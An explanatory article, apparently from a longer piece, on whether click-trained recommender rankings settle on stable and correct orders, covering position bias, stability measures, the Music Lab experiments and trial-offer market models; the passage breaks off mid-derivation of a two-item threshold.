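# Stable rankings in recommender systems that learn from the clicks they cause

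## What a stable ranking is and how clicks unsettle it

A recommender system is software that scores items for each user and shows them in an order, called a ranking, with the highest-scoring items first. Online shops use recommender systems to order products, music services to build playlists, and social networks to arrange posts. Most systems learn their scores from interactions, which are recorded user actions on an item, such as clicks, votes, purchases or ratings. Users respond mostly to items near the top, and the operator then refits the system to those responses, a step called retraining. Each ranking therefore helps produce the data for the next one, in a cycle called a feedback loop. Researchers have studied since 2006 whether this loop settles and, if so, whether it settles on a good order.

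### From recorded interactions to a list

The record of interactions can be treated as a large grid, with a row for each user, a column for each item and a mark wherever a user clicked. Nearly all of the cells are empty, and the system fills them with predictions. One common method, matrix factorisation, gives each user and each item a short list of numbers, then multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results to get a score. Suppose a film service uses two numbers, one for comedy and one for suspense. A viewer with 0.9 and 0.1 and a film with 0.8 and 0.3 together give a score of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. The training procedure adjusts these numbers until the scores match the recorded clicks as closely as possible. The system then sorts the items by score and shows the first few.

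Large services use neural networks to produce the numbers, but the steps are much the same. *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (Dzhoha, Vlasov and colleagues, 2024) describes the model that orders the catalogue of the fashion retailer Zalando. One network condenses a customer's past clicks and purchases into a list of numbers, a second does the same for each item, and the model uses the product of the two lists to predict whether the customer will act on the item. The training data came from 250 million browsing sessions. The feed code that the social network X published in January 2026 also ranks posts by the predicted probability that a user will engage with them, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*.

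The empty cells are the weak point because they may mean either that the user saw the item and passed it over or that the system never showed it. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that only recommended items receive feedback, which also biases evaluation when an operator adds that feedback to the test data. A new model can then score well partly by predicting clicks that its predecessor's choices made possible. In *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, Burghardt and Lerman (2021) used simulated users because real data cannot show whether a person would have chosen an item that the system never recommended to them.

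### Exposure and position bias

Users do not look equally at all the items on the list. Exposure, or how much users see an item, depends mainly on the item's position. Islam (2026), in *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback*, notes that a click can depend on what the system shows, where it places the item, how often the item appears and how earlier recommendations shaped the user's behaviour. Position bias is the tendency to choose an item because it is high on the list, whatever its quality. Quality here means the probability that users would choose the item if position and other people's choices had no effect.

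Dzhoha and colleagues make position bias exact with a standard assumption, the examination hypothesis, under which a user clicks on an item if and only if the user both sees it and finds it relevant. If seeing and finding relevant are independent at a given position k, then

P(click at position k) = P(seen at position k) × P(relevant).

The first factor on the right is the position bias. In a common model, it is proportional to k^(−β), where β sets how steeply attention falls with position k. Every position gets the same attention if β = 0, while if β = 1 the second position gets half as much as the first, and the tenth gets a tenth.

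The effect of position on clicks is hard to measure because a working system puts its best items on top, so a fall in clicks down the page may only reflect worse items further down. Shuffling the results removes this ambiguity. *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025) used search results that the travel site Expedia had sorted at random, and estimated that the odds of a click on the same listing are about a third lower in tenth place than in first, for a visitor with the same earlier clicks. *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (2025) followed a single hotel through different positions and found that its chance of a click was clearly higher in first and third place than its average across random positions.

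Newer page designs have not removed the effect. Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, recorded the gaze of 36 people on simulated Google pages with an AI-written summary above the ten usual links. The summary drew the most attention. Below it, participants looked at the first link for about 100 milliseconds per word, the second for 70 and the third for 55, and clicks followed rank closely. Because the links were in Google's own order, the effect of position can't be separated from that of relevance here, as it can in the shuffled Expedia results.

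### Once round the loop

A music site lists two songs of exactly equal quality, A and B, one above the other. Every visitor clicks on one of them, and the upper song gets 60 of every 100 clicks solely because of its position. After each hundred visitors, the site reorders the songs by total clicks so far. This rule is a popularity ranking, and retraining it only means counting clicks. Both songs start with zero clicks, so the site tosses a coin, and A goes on top.

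A gets more exposure in the top position, so the first hundred visitors click A 60 times and B 40 times. The site recounts the clicks and lists A first again because it is ahead. After two hundred visitors the count is 120 to 80, and after a thousand it is 600 to 400. A's lead has grown from 20 clicks to 200, even though the visitors like both songs equally.

These figures are averages, and chance can change the outcome, but mostly at the beginning. If each click independently has a 60% chance of going to the upper song, B is ahead after the first hundred visitors in fewer than 2 trials out of 100. Later, B would also have to overcome A's accumulated lead. A's share of the clicks never rises above 60% on average, but the gap in clicks grows, and so does the apparent evidence that A is better, even though B would have the 600 clicks if the coin had landed the other way.

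The example is a special case of the choice model that Dzhoha and colleagues use. In their model, an item's chance of getting the click is its position weight times its relevance, divided by the sum of that product over the whole list. With position weights of 3 and 2 and equal relevance, the upper song's chance is 3 / (3 + 2), or 60%. For a large catalogue, they approximate the fall in popularity from the best-selling item downwards with an exponential curve of rate λ. Position bias replaces λ with a larger rate λ′, so the curve is steeper and the most popular items get more of the interactions. They express the loop's contribution as (λ′ − λ) / λ.

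They also tried to remove the position effect from Zalando's live ranking. They trained a new model with each article's position as an input, then replaced the position with a fixed default value when the model served customers. Over several weeks, the average popularity of the top six articles was 5.7% lower than with the old model, and customer engagement did not change significantly. The drop fits the idea that some of the popularity had come from position, but comparing two models over a few weeks cannot show how a gap builds up over many rounds of retraining.

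Real loops involve more than two songs and a counter. In the simulations in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), the system scores every item for every user and lists the top 20. A user takes an item from the list with a set probability and otherwise picks from items they already know about. The researchers retrain the model at the end of each month. Choices made outside the list weaken the loop because they add data that the ranking did not directly cause, but the remaining distortions can still build up. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes the same cycle, from exposure to behaviour to training data and back to exposure, and argues that biases accumulate with each pass.

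### Four meanings of "stable"

Researchers use the word "stable" for four different properties of such a system.

| Term | Definition | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Stable across runs | The same items end up on top when the whole process starts again from the same conditions | Two branches of a bookshop open with the same stock, and a month later the same novels lead both bestseller tables |
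| Stable to small data changes | Adding, removing or altering a few interactions leaves the ranked lists nearly the same | A shop deletes one stranger's purchase from its records, and your recommendations stay as they were |
| Stable under retraining | Refitting the model on the data it caused returns the same model | A canteen lists dishes by last week's sales, and this week's sales give the same order |
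| Stable preferences | Users' tastes stay close to what they were before the recommendations began | A listener who liked jazz and folk equally still does after a year of playlists |

Burghardt and Lerman define instability as wide variation in an item's popularity from one simulation to the next. Music Lab, a 2006 experiment, also compared separate runs, with different groups of listeners each producing their own song chart. In *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2022) alter a single interaction, retrain the model and compare the lists. They hold the random elements of training fixed so that any difference must come from the data. A model that is stable under retraining is called "performatively stable".

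Stability of preferences is a property of the users. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) describes a loop linking what users engage with, what the system shows them and what they think. The algorithm sets only the link from engagement to what the system shows. Human psychology and the rest of society determine the other two links.

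None of these properties guarantees the others, as the two songs show. With A on top, the visitors' clicks put A on top again, so that order is stable under retraining. With 600 clicks to 400, removing one click doesn't change the order, so it is also stable to small data changes. Visitors' tastes haven't changed either. But the order is not stable across runs, because a coin toss chose it, and B on top would have been just as stable under retraining.

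A ranking can also be stable across runs but not under retraining. Imagine a restaurant guide that ranks two restaurants by last week's visits, in a town where diners avoid whichever one is listed first because they expect a crowd. The order flips every week, so it is never stable under retraining. But every run that starts from the same order goes through the same flips, so after ten weeks the same restaurant is on top in every run. A news service might also lead all its readers towards one topic and finish with that topic on top each time. Its ranking would be stable across runs even though its readers' preferences had changed. Stray and colleagues expect a loop that changes what people think to reach some form of equilibrium eventually, if only because people have limited hours and other sources of information. At that equilibrium, users' tastes could be far from where they began.

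### A stable order can be the wrong one

Now suppose B is the better song and would get 55 of every 100 clicks if position had no effect, but A still wins the opening coin toss. With the same position weights, A receives 3 × 0.45 = 1.35 against B's 2 × 0.55 = 1.10. This gives A 55% of the clicks, so retraining keeps the worse song on top. If B had started on top, it would have received about 65%. Retraining therefore preserves whichever order came first, even though only the order with B on top is right. To climb from second place on average clicks, B would need to be more than 1.5 times as likely as A to be chosen when position has no effect.

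Even when exposure does not influence a ranking, the ranking can be stable without being good. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) counts a model as resistant to exposure bias if the pattern of exposure does not affect its long-run rankings. It adds that such a model need not reach the true ranking, because other biases may remain. An alphabetical list is an extreme case, since clicks cannot change its order and that order has no connection with quality.

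Some instability is also harmless to users. When two songs are equally good, listeners lose nothing if one run ranks A higher and the next ranks B higher, though the difference may matter to the musicians.

### Measures of agreement and inequality

Burghardt and Lerman test stability across runs by repeating a simulation and correlating the items' popularity in one run with their popularity in another. A correlation of 1 means that the pattern of popularity repeated itself, and 0 means that popularity in one run does not linearly predict popularity in the other. They test separately whether the outcome is good by correlating popularity with the items' true probabilities of being chosen, which they know because they built the simulated users.

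Measuring how a small change in the data affects a ranking requires comparing whole lists. The usual accuracy scores are not enough because they depend only on the position of the one item that the user went on to choose. Oh and colleagues point out that these scores can stay the same while every other item moves. A common alternative is Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of items that both lists put in the same order, subtracts the pairs that they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. The result ranges from 1 for identical lists to −1 for reversed lists.

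Tau has two drawbacks for recommenders. It gives a swap at the bottom of the list the same weight as a swap at the top, where users look, and it requires both lists to contain the same items. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced rank-biased overlap to deal with incomplete lists and lists that share only some members. At each depth d it takes the share A(d) of the top d items that the two lists have in common, and then averages these shares with weights that shrink further down:

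RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × A(d), summed over d = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Rank-biased overlap ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. The parameter p, often 0.9, sets how quickly the weights fall down the list. With p at 0.9, two lists of 100 items that differ only in the order of the first two items have a rank-biased overlap of 0.90. If the 50th and 51st items are swapped instead, it stays above 0.999. Kendall's tau is 0.9996 in both cases.

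Scores from different studies should be compared with care. Oh and colleagues give roughly 0.5 as the overlap of two randomly shuffled lists, which matches a plain average over all depths, but with p = 0.9 the formula yields only about 0.01 for lists of 1,000 items. Ties can also distort scores. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, found ties in most of the search-engine rankings they examined, and showed that breaking them by document number makes lists look more alike than they are. A simpler measure, the Jaccard similarity, ignores order and divides the number of items that two top-ten lists share by the number of distinct items across the two lists. Two lists with eight items in common score 8/12, or 0.67.

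The Gini coefficient describes a single outcome. It measures how unevenly interactions fall across items, from 0 when all are equally popular to 1 when one item takes everything. Barlacchi and colleagues compute it by adding up the differences in popularity between all pairs of items:

G = Σ Σ |s(i) − s(j)| / (2 × n² × s̄),

where s(i) is the number of interactions with item i, n is the number of items and s̄ is their average popularity. The double sum counts each pair in both directions. With few items the maximum falls short of 1, and for two songs it is 0.5. The outcome of 600 clicks to 400 gives 0.1. So does every earlier stage at 60% to 40%, and so does the run in which B wins, even though the correlation between the two runs is −1. A low and steady Gini coefficient is therefore compatible with a chart whose winner depends on a coin toss.

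## Experiments on popularity rankings since 2006

A single chart cannot show whether its winner was good or lucky, because nobody sees how the same market would have turned out a second time. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) addressed this problem by running many copies of a small music market at once, on a website called Music Lab, to test whether the results were stable across runs.

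### Music Lab

The site offered 48 songs by unknown bands. The researchers drew the bands at random from a music-hosting site and dropped those that had toured widely or attracted many page views. They showed the list to a student radio DJ and a music editor, neither of whom recognised any of the names. Most of the 14,341 participants came from Bolt, a website popular with American teenagers. They picked songs to hear from a menu, rated each one they picked from one to five stars, and could then download it.

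A fifth of the participants, picked at random, entered an independent condition, where the menu showed only the names of bands and songs, in random order. The rest entered one of eight "worlds", where the menu also showed how many times each song had been downloaded in that world. All counts started at zero, and downloads in one world never appeared in another, so the worlds were eight separate runs of the same market. Each world had about 700 participants, and the independent condition had about 1,400. Downloads in the independent condition measured the songs' quality, at least for this audience, because participants there couldn't see what others had downloaded.

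The researchers ran the whole experiment twice between October 2004 and March 2005, with a different menu each time. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, give the main measurements:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 7,149 | 7,192 |
| Menu in the eight worlds | Grid in random order, with download counts | Single column sorted by downloads, with download counts |
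| Chance that a participant played the most downloaded song | About 20% | Almost 50% |
| Chance that a participant played a song of middling popularity | About 7% | About 5% |
| Gini coefficient of downloads, lowest and highest world | 0.28 and 0.42 | 0.45 and 0.56 |

In both experiments, all eight worlds were more unequal than the independent condition. In the second experiment, the list in each world was ranked by popularity, and every world was more unequal than any in the first experiment. The Gini coefficient in the second experiment's independent condition was only 0.19.

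Salganik and colleagues also tested whether the same songs became popular in every world, since inequality would matter less if the same good songs always did. They measured unpredictability by taking each song's share of the downloads in each world and averaging the gap between worlds over all 28 pairs. A song with 2% of the downloads in one world and 8% in another has a gap of six percentage points. Some gap would arise even without social influence because each world had different participants, so the researchers also split the independent participants into random halves a thousand times and measured the gap between the halves. In both experiments, the worlds differed from one another significantly more than the halves did. Unpredictability was about 50% higher with the sorted list than with the grid, though that increase fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance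 (p ≈ 0.06).

Quality still mattered, in that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Middling songs had the least predictable chart positions, which mathematical models have since helped to explain. Low download counts probably contributed too. A world in the second experiment recorded about 1,000 downloads, or 21 per song on average, so a handful of downloads could move a middling song several places. The best songs, however, had the least predictable share of downloads, since a good song was fairly sure of a decent place but not of becoming a runaway hit.

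Both inequality and unpredictability had levelled off by the end of each experiment, so more participants would probably not have made the worlds' rankings converge. An outsider could not have predicted the winner before the first download, but much of the uncertainty seems to lie at the start of a run. In *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market*, Ormerod and Glass (2009) derived a rule for identifying the eventual winner early in a run, and it worked well, though not perfectly, on data they had not used to build it.

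The comparison between the two menus is weaker than those within each experiment. The second experiment changed both the layout and the order of the songs, and it recruited participants from different parts of Bolt. In the first experiment 36% of participants were female, compared with 74% in the second. Salganik and colleagues doubted that the difference in participants had much effect. The songs' average chart places in the two experiments had a correlation of 0.93, which suggests that the two audiences had similar tastes.

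Salganik and Watts repeated the sorted version with 2,930 older and more international participants, in two worlds and one independent condition. Downloads were about as unequal as before, but the two worlds resembled each other more than those of the second experiment had. Participants in these worlds played an average of 7.2 songs each, compared with 3.5 earlier, and Salganik and Watts suspect that this wider listening kept good songs from being overlooked. Two worlds provide only thin evidence for that. The new audience had different favourites. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds with mostly teenage participants, but fifth and sixth in the two new ones.

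Music Lab had one chart per world and 48 songs that never changed. A personalised recommender has no common chart, and it can learn that one listener likes ballads and another doesn't. The experiment could not test whether personalisation makes outcomes more or less repeatable, because the menu depended only on total downloads and each person took part only once.

### The chart turned upside down

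Salganik and Watts next tested whether a false popularity ranking could become true once people saw it. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), they ran a similar market with 12,207 participants and inverted the songs' true popularity, so that the least downloaded song appeared to be the most downloaded and vice versa. They then let new downloads add to the false counts.

For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run, so the market as a whole did not settle into the reverse of the original chart. Popularity still matched the songs' appeal less closely than it did without the inversion, and participants downloaded fewer songs overall.

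The recovery requires some listeners to ignore the chart. Van de Rijt's *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how this could work. Many people choose the most popular option, but a substantial number choose the best one instead. Their choices raise its relative popularity, which gives the next people a reason to choose it too, until it takes the lead. The paper presents this as a theoretical possibility, alongside the more familiar one that a false lead lasts. The inverted chart produced both outcomes in one market, and which outcome a song had seems to have depended on the size of the quality gap.

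Operators of real recommenders rarely invert a ranking, but a promotion or a burst of fake clicks can give a poor item an unearned lead. The experiment suggests that, for ordinary items, such a lead can outlast its cause. It does not show what happens when the system also compares an item's clicks with its exposure, which would reveal that people were passing over the top song.

### Rank or other people's choices

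In the sorted lists of Music Lab's second experiment, the item in first place also had the largest count beside it, and no group of participants saw a sorted list without counts. The experiment therefore could not separate the effect of position from the effect of seeing what others chose.

The first experiment isolates the effect of the counts, because each participant saw the songs in a different random order. Participants in its independent condition played 3.7 of the 48 songs on average, so any one song had about an 8% chance of being played. In the worlds, having the highest count raised that chance to about 20%. In the second experiment, which also sorted the songs by count, the chance was almost 50%. If the two audiences were comparable, sorting raised the chance more than the counts did, although the switch to a single column may explain part of the second increase.

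Position and counts may also act on different decisions. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the Music Lab data as two steps, first playing a song and then downloading it, and found that social influence affected only the first. The totals from the second experiment fit this account, since 40% of plays in the social-influence worlds led to a download, against 38% in the independent condition. The difference was larger in the third experiment, at 19% against 14%. Counts may have influenced the decision to download there, or they may only have led people to songs that were more to their taste.

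Other people's votes can influence readers' judgements even when the votes don't affect the order of items. In a 2013 study, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested this on a social news site where readers voted comments up or down. Out of 101,281 comments, they gave a random selection a single up-vote or down-vote at the moment of posting. The site did not sort comments by score, so the artificial vote could not move a comment to a better position. The first reader to see a comment with an artificial up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up than the first reader of an untouched comment, and its final score was 25% higher on average. Artificial down-votes had no such lasting effect, because readers tended to correct them.

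Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes the result as path dependence in ratings, where the final score depends on the order in which votes arrive. The effect varied with the topic of the discussion and came from both more people voting and changed opinions. A recommender that learned from these scores would treat the extra 25% as evidence of quality. The experiment did not test this step, because the votes did not affect the order of the comments.

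In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) varied the position of posts separately from the display of their vote and comment counts. They showed screenshots of Reddit's feed of popular posts to 585 American users of the discussion site. Each screenshot held ten posts, and participants picked one to three that they would like to read more about. The researchers rotated the posts so that each one appeared in every position with nearly the same neighbours. Only about half of the participants saw the counts.

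Participants picked the top post in about 36% of screenshots and the tenth in about 24%. After adjustment for differences between posts and participants, the odds of a pick were roughly 40% lower in positions six to ten than in first place. (The odds are the chance of a pick divided by the chance of no pick, so they fall by more than the chance does.) Only 27 of the 585 participants mentioned position as a reason for their choices. Position did not affect how relevant, trustworthy or well made the posts seemed, which agrees with Krumme and colleagues' finding that the influence is mainly on what people try.

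Showing the counts had no clear effect. It increased the odds by an estimated 14%, but the data were compatible with anything from a 23% fall to a 63% rise, so the effect could still be sizeable. The setting may also explain part of the contrast with Music Lab. All ten posts had already become popular on Reddit, whereas Music Lab's counts began at zero, so a song with a few early downloads could stand out.

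Chan and colleagues used fixed screenshots, so their study measured how ranking affected choices but not how those choices would affect later rankings. It also found that interest in a post's topic raised the odds of a pick by 40%, about as much as placement in the lower half of the feed reduced them. Because the study rotated posts through different positions, it could separate the effects of interest and position, which are mixed together in the click records of a working recommender.

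### Position as a measure of a platform's power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, use the effect of position to measure how far a platform can steer its users. They define performative power as

P = sup over f of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where |U| is the number of users and the sum runs over all of them. The term z(u) is what user u does as things stand, z_f(u) is what the same user would do if the platform took action f, and dist measures the difference between the two. E stands for the average over chance. The formula takes each action open to the platform, averages the change in behaviour over all users, and keeps the largest result, which is what "sup" means here.

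Nobody can try every action, but the effect of any single action gives a lower bound on P. Hardt and colleagues use a small action, swapping two neighbouring items. A platform that sorts items by score can do this by changing the scores slightly, as long as the change is larger than the gap between the two scores. In the earlier example of two equally good songs, a swap would cut song A's clicks from 60 per 100 visitors to 40. If z(u) is 1 when a visitor clicks on A and 0 otherwise, the site's performative power is at least 0.2. Researchers can get lower bounds from existing estimates of position effects in the same way, without knowing the platform's prices, competitors or aims.

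The measure is relevant to retraining because it distinguishes learning users' behaviour from steering it. A platform with low performative power can do no better than fit its model to the data it already has, while one with high power may gain more by moving users towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable. In the theoretical market that Hardt and colleagues analyse, the ability to personalise increases this power, while competition and outside options reduce it.

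*Performative Prediction* (2023), a later overview of the field, states that the effect of position gives a lower bound on performative power, provided that users do not interfere with one another. In a popularity ranking they do interfere, since one visitor's click can change the list that the next visitor sees. An estimate of the position effect therefore describes the immediate response to a new order and cannot be scaled up to predict where the feedback loop will settle.

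Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, applied the idea to online search. They built a browser extension that quietly rearranged participants' search results at random, to imitate an update to the search algorithm, and recorded tens of thousands of clicks on the results. The method doesn't need the search engine's cooperation and, unlike an experiment with screenshots, it records what people do when they are looking for things they actually want.

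Their case study was the European Commission's antitrust investigation into Google's comparison shopping service. The central question in such a dispute is close to how an arrangement of results affects clicks. In a recommender that learns from clicks, those clicks also affect later rankings. The experiment could not measure that second effect, because the extension changed only what its own users saw while the search engine went on ranking for everyone else. It therefore could not show how the engine would have changed if all its users had seen the new order and it had then learned from their clicks. People who type in a query also know roughly what they are looking for, so viewers of a recommended feed may depend on the order more or less than searchers do.

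### Popularity rankings with personalisation

In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026), D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues let human participants reshape a ranking as they used it, and added a simple form of personalisation. Their two experiments and set of simulations support different conclusions.

The first experiment measured behaviour without a feedback loop. In May and June 2025, 432 Americans stated their political position on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. For each topic, they then saw ten news articles about the same event in random order, each labelled with the political leaning of its source. They clicked on one article and said whether they would like it or share it. All else equal, an article was 1.09 times as likely to be clicked as the one directly below it. Over nine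 steps, this makes the first article about 2.2 times as likely to be clicked as the tenth.

Participants also favoured articles that matched their own position. Those with extreme views clicked on such articles about 1.5 times as often as expected by chance, and those in the centre about twice as often. After clicking, about half of the participants with extreme views said they would like or share the article, compared with 30% to 40% of the others.

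In the second experiment, 1,534 participants used rankings that changed with each click. The researchers compared two designs. The first ranked articles by popularity, with a single list for everyone and one point per click. The second kept separate lists for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants, and gave an article 100 extra points whenever someone liked or shared it. Each design ran three times for each of the four topics, for a total of 24 runs of roughly 250 clicks each.

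On the common list, centrist articles rose to an average position of 2.4. Extreme-right articles averaged 7.7 on that list but 3.2 on the right-leaning participants' list, and extreme-left articles averaged 6.0 on the common list but 4.1 on the left-leaning participants' list. Clicks on extreme articles from a participant's own side rose by about 20% among both left- and right-leaning participants, largely replacing clicks on centrist articles. The choices of centrist participants did not change significantly.

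D'Ignazi and colleagues measured extremism as the average distance of the clicked articles from the political centre. Extremism rose in all four topics, and the rise was significant in all but climate change. The gap between the left's clicks and the right's widened in every topic except gender policies.

These tests treat clicks as separate observations, although each click in a run depends partly on earlier ones. The researchers therefore grouped consecutive clicks into blocks of 10 to 50 and found the same pattern of significant results. They could not test significance with each run as one observation, because three runs per topic and design were too few. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the two designs lead to different lists on average more strongly than the claim that either design is stable across runs.

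The second design added personalisation and the reward for engagement together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The researchers examined each effect in simulations, where 250 artificial users behaved according to the tendencies measured in the first experiment. They ran each setting 1,000 times. Increasing either feature made the clicked articles more extreme and widened the gap between left and right, and personalisation widened the gap more.

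Simulated and human results had a correlation of 0.88 across the eight combinations of topic and design. This supports the model for the two designs that people used. It is weaker support for the model's account of each feature alone, because no participant saw a personalised list without the engagement reward, or the reward without a personalised list.

Even the personalised design was much simpler than a commercial recommender. It sorted people into three groups by their own statements and ranked ten articles by points. Each participant saw one list per topic, so the shift towards extreme articles came from changes in the lists, not from gradual changes in readers' tastes.

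## When a popularity ranking finds the better item, 2014 to 2026

A popularity ranking can correct a bad start only if the better item collects clicks faster than its rival while ranked below it. In Music Lab, the best songs never did very badly and middling songs could finish almost anywhere, but the experiment could not show how much better a song had to be to overcome a bad start. Since 2014, researchers have used mathematical models to work out the exact conditions. Most of these models address whether repeated runs produce the same ranking.

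### The trial-offer market

In a trial-offer market, people try a product before they decide whether to buy it. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets*, built a model of such a market on Krumme and colleagues' two-step analysis of the Music Lab data. The first version of their study dates from 2014. Each song has an appeal A, which measures how strongly its title and band name attract listeners, and a quality q, which is the probability that someone who plays the song goes on to download it. A wonderful song with a dull title has high quality and low appeal. Each place in the list also has a visibility v. In its simplest form, the model gives the chance that the next visitor plays song i as

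P(play i) = v(i) × [A(i) + D(i)] / Σ v(j) × [A(j) + D(j)],

where v(i) is the visibility of the song's current place, D(i) is its number of downloads so far, and the sum runs over all songs.

Downloads affect this chance directly because visitors see the counts. In a popularity ranking, they also affect v(i) because the most downloaded songs get the most visible places. Abeliuk and colleagues argue that a popularity ranking therefore "uses social influence twice" and relies too heavily on download counts, which depend partly on how many people happened to play each song.

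Downloads divided by plays is a better guide to quality. A song with 300 plays and 90 downloads has an estimated quality of 0.3 wherever it stood in the list, because in this model, position affects only whether people press play. In simulations that began with ten test listens per song, these estimates soon came close to the true values. The method requires a site to record trials separately from purchases, but many sites record only a single click or vote.

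Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues (2018), in *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, studied the quality ranking, which sorts products by q and never changes the order. They proved that under this ranking the best product's share of all purchases approaches 100% with probability 1, whatever the products' appeal and whatever happens early on.

This happens because the best product's purchase count grows fastest. The chance that the next purchase is product i is proportional to v(i) × q(i) × [A(i) + D(i)], so each count grows roughly like a savings account with an interest rate of v × q. The quality ranking gives the best product the most visible place, and so the highest rate. If two products have rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the faster one grows about 250-fold in the time the slower one grows a hundredfold. The ratio between them keeps rising without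 limit, so the product with the higher rate eventually overcomes the other's early lead.

This argument fails under a popularity ranking because a product that gets ahead by luck also gets the more visible place, which raises its rate. If the gap in quality is small, the worse product grows faster than the better one for as long as it stays on top, like the worse song in the earlier two-song example.

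Van Hentenryck and colleagues attribute unpredictable markets to the ranking rule rather than to social influence. They ran 400 simulations of each rule, each with 50 songs and 20,000 plays. With the quality ranking, the best song had the most downloads in every run and its total hardly varied, while totals varied widely from run to run with the popularity ranking. This difference remained when they gave the best songs the least appeal.

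Abeliuk and colleagues had tested a more elaborate rule, the performance ranking, which recalculates the order to maximise expected downloads from the next visitor. It reliably identified the best song when appeal and quality were unrelated, but not when the best songs had the least appeal. Maximising the next download can also reduce later downloads. In a three-product example that Van Hentenryck and colleagues worked out by hand, the performance ranking yields more expected purchases than the quality ranking from the first visitor, but fewer over two visitors (0.946 against 0.975).

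Music Lab only partly supports the conclusion about ranking rules. Its worlds differed by more than chance even when the songs were in random order, so visible counts can cause some unpredictability without a popularity ranking. The theorem also describes the outcome after unlimited purchases, while a Music Lab world had only hundreds of listeners. The theorem assumes that all customers agree on quality, and it gives the second-best product a share of zero even if it is almost as good as the best.

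### How strongly people follow the counts

The theorem also depends on how people respond to popularity. In the formula above, doubling the downloads doubles the plays once downloads outweigh appeal. Maldonado, Van Hentenryck and colleagues (2015), in *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias*, raised the download count to a power c and kept the order of the products fixed.

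If c is below 1, popularity has diminishing returns. The market then settles on a single set of shares, which do not depend on the products' initial appeal or on early luck. Each product's share is proportional to

(v × q)^(1/(1−c)).

For two products with v × q of 0.6 and 0.5, the first gets 59% of purchases when the power c is 0.5, 86% when c is 0.9, and all of them when c is 1. Above 1, the market becomes unpredictable again. Typically one product takes everything, but which one depends on the start and on the first few purchases. This happens even though the ranking order never changes, so a good ranking rule cannot guarantee a predictable market if people follow the crowd strongly enough.

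A site has some control over c because it decides what to display. For example, if people responded in proportion to the number they saw, showing the square root of the purchase count would correspond to c = 0.5. Maldonado and colleagues found in simulations that markets with c below 1 settled quickly. They also found that the quality ranking produced more purchases than the popularity ranking.

The outcome can become unpredictable again if the items change. *Dynamics in Two-Sided Attention Markets* (Zhu, Cheung and Xie, 2025) adds creators who earn more when their items are popular and who adjust quality, at a cost, to maximise profit. In three examples with c between 0.1 and 0.5, the market reached a single end state, settled in different end states depending on where it began, or moved towards a state in which some items received no attention.

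### A threshold for two answers

The trial-offer results cover fixed orders and simulations of changing ones. In *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020) derived a threshold for the popularity ranking itself in the simplest case of two items and measured the threshold's main component in an experiment.

They recruited about 1,800 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each person answered ten questions that had correct answers but were hard to answer by eye, such as how many dots a picture contained or how many times larger one shape was than another. The researchers divided the subjects into three conditions:

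- 596 people typed in their own guesses.
- 586 people chose the better of two answers, one above the other, without any explanation of the order.
- 587 people made the same kind of choice, but a label described the first answer as the more popular one. The label was false, as the researchers had generated both answers and ordered them at random.

Subjects chose the first answer 52% of the time without the label and 59% of the time with it. The order was random, so the first answer was no better on average than the second, yet both figures exceed 50% by more than chance would explain.

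The typed guesses provided a measure of quality that did not depend on anyone's choice between answers. Burghardt and colleagues put the guesses for all questions on a common scale and assumed that each subject in the other two conditions also had a private guess in mind. A subject without any bias would choose whichever answer was closer to that guess. Let s be the share of people who would choose the first answer on this basis. The model then adds two biases. With probability r a subject picks at random, and otherwise, with probability p, the subject takes the first answer regardless of its quality. This gives

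P(first answer) = r/2 + (1 − r) × [p + (1 − p) × s].

The best fit was p = 0.05 and r = 0.28 without the label, and p = 0.21 and r = 0.08 with it. Because s averages one half under random ordering, the fitted model implies that people choose the first answer 51.8% of the time without the label and 59.7% with it, close to what the subjects did. It also implies that the label mainly changed the kind of mistake people made. The share of choices that ignored quality, r + (1 − r) × p, fell slightly from 32% to 27%, but more of these choices were picks of the first answer, which don't cancel out the way random picks do.

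To find the threshold, suppose that the better answer is in second place, and let s now be the share of people who would prefer it without bias. It receives a vote with probability

r/2 + (1 − r) × (1 − p) × s.

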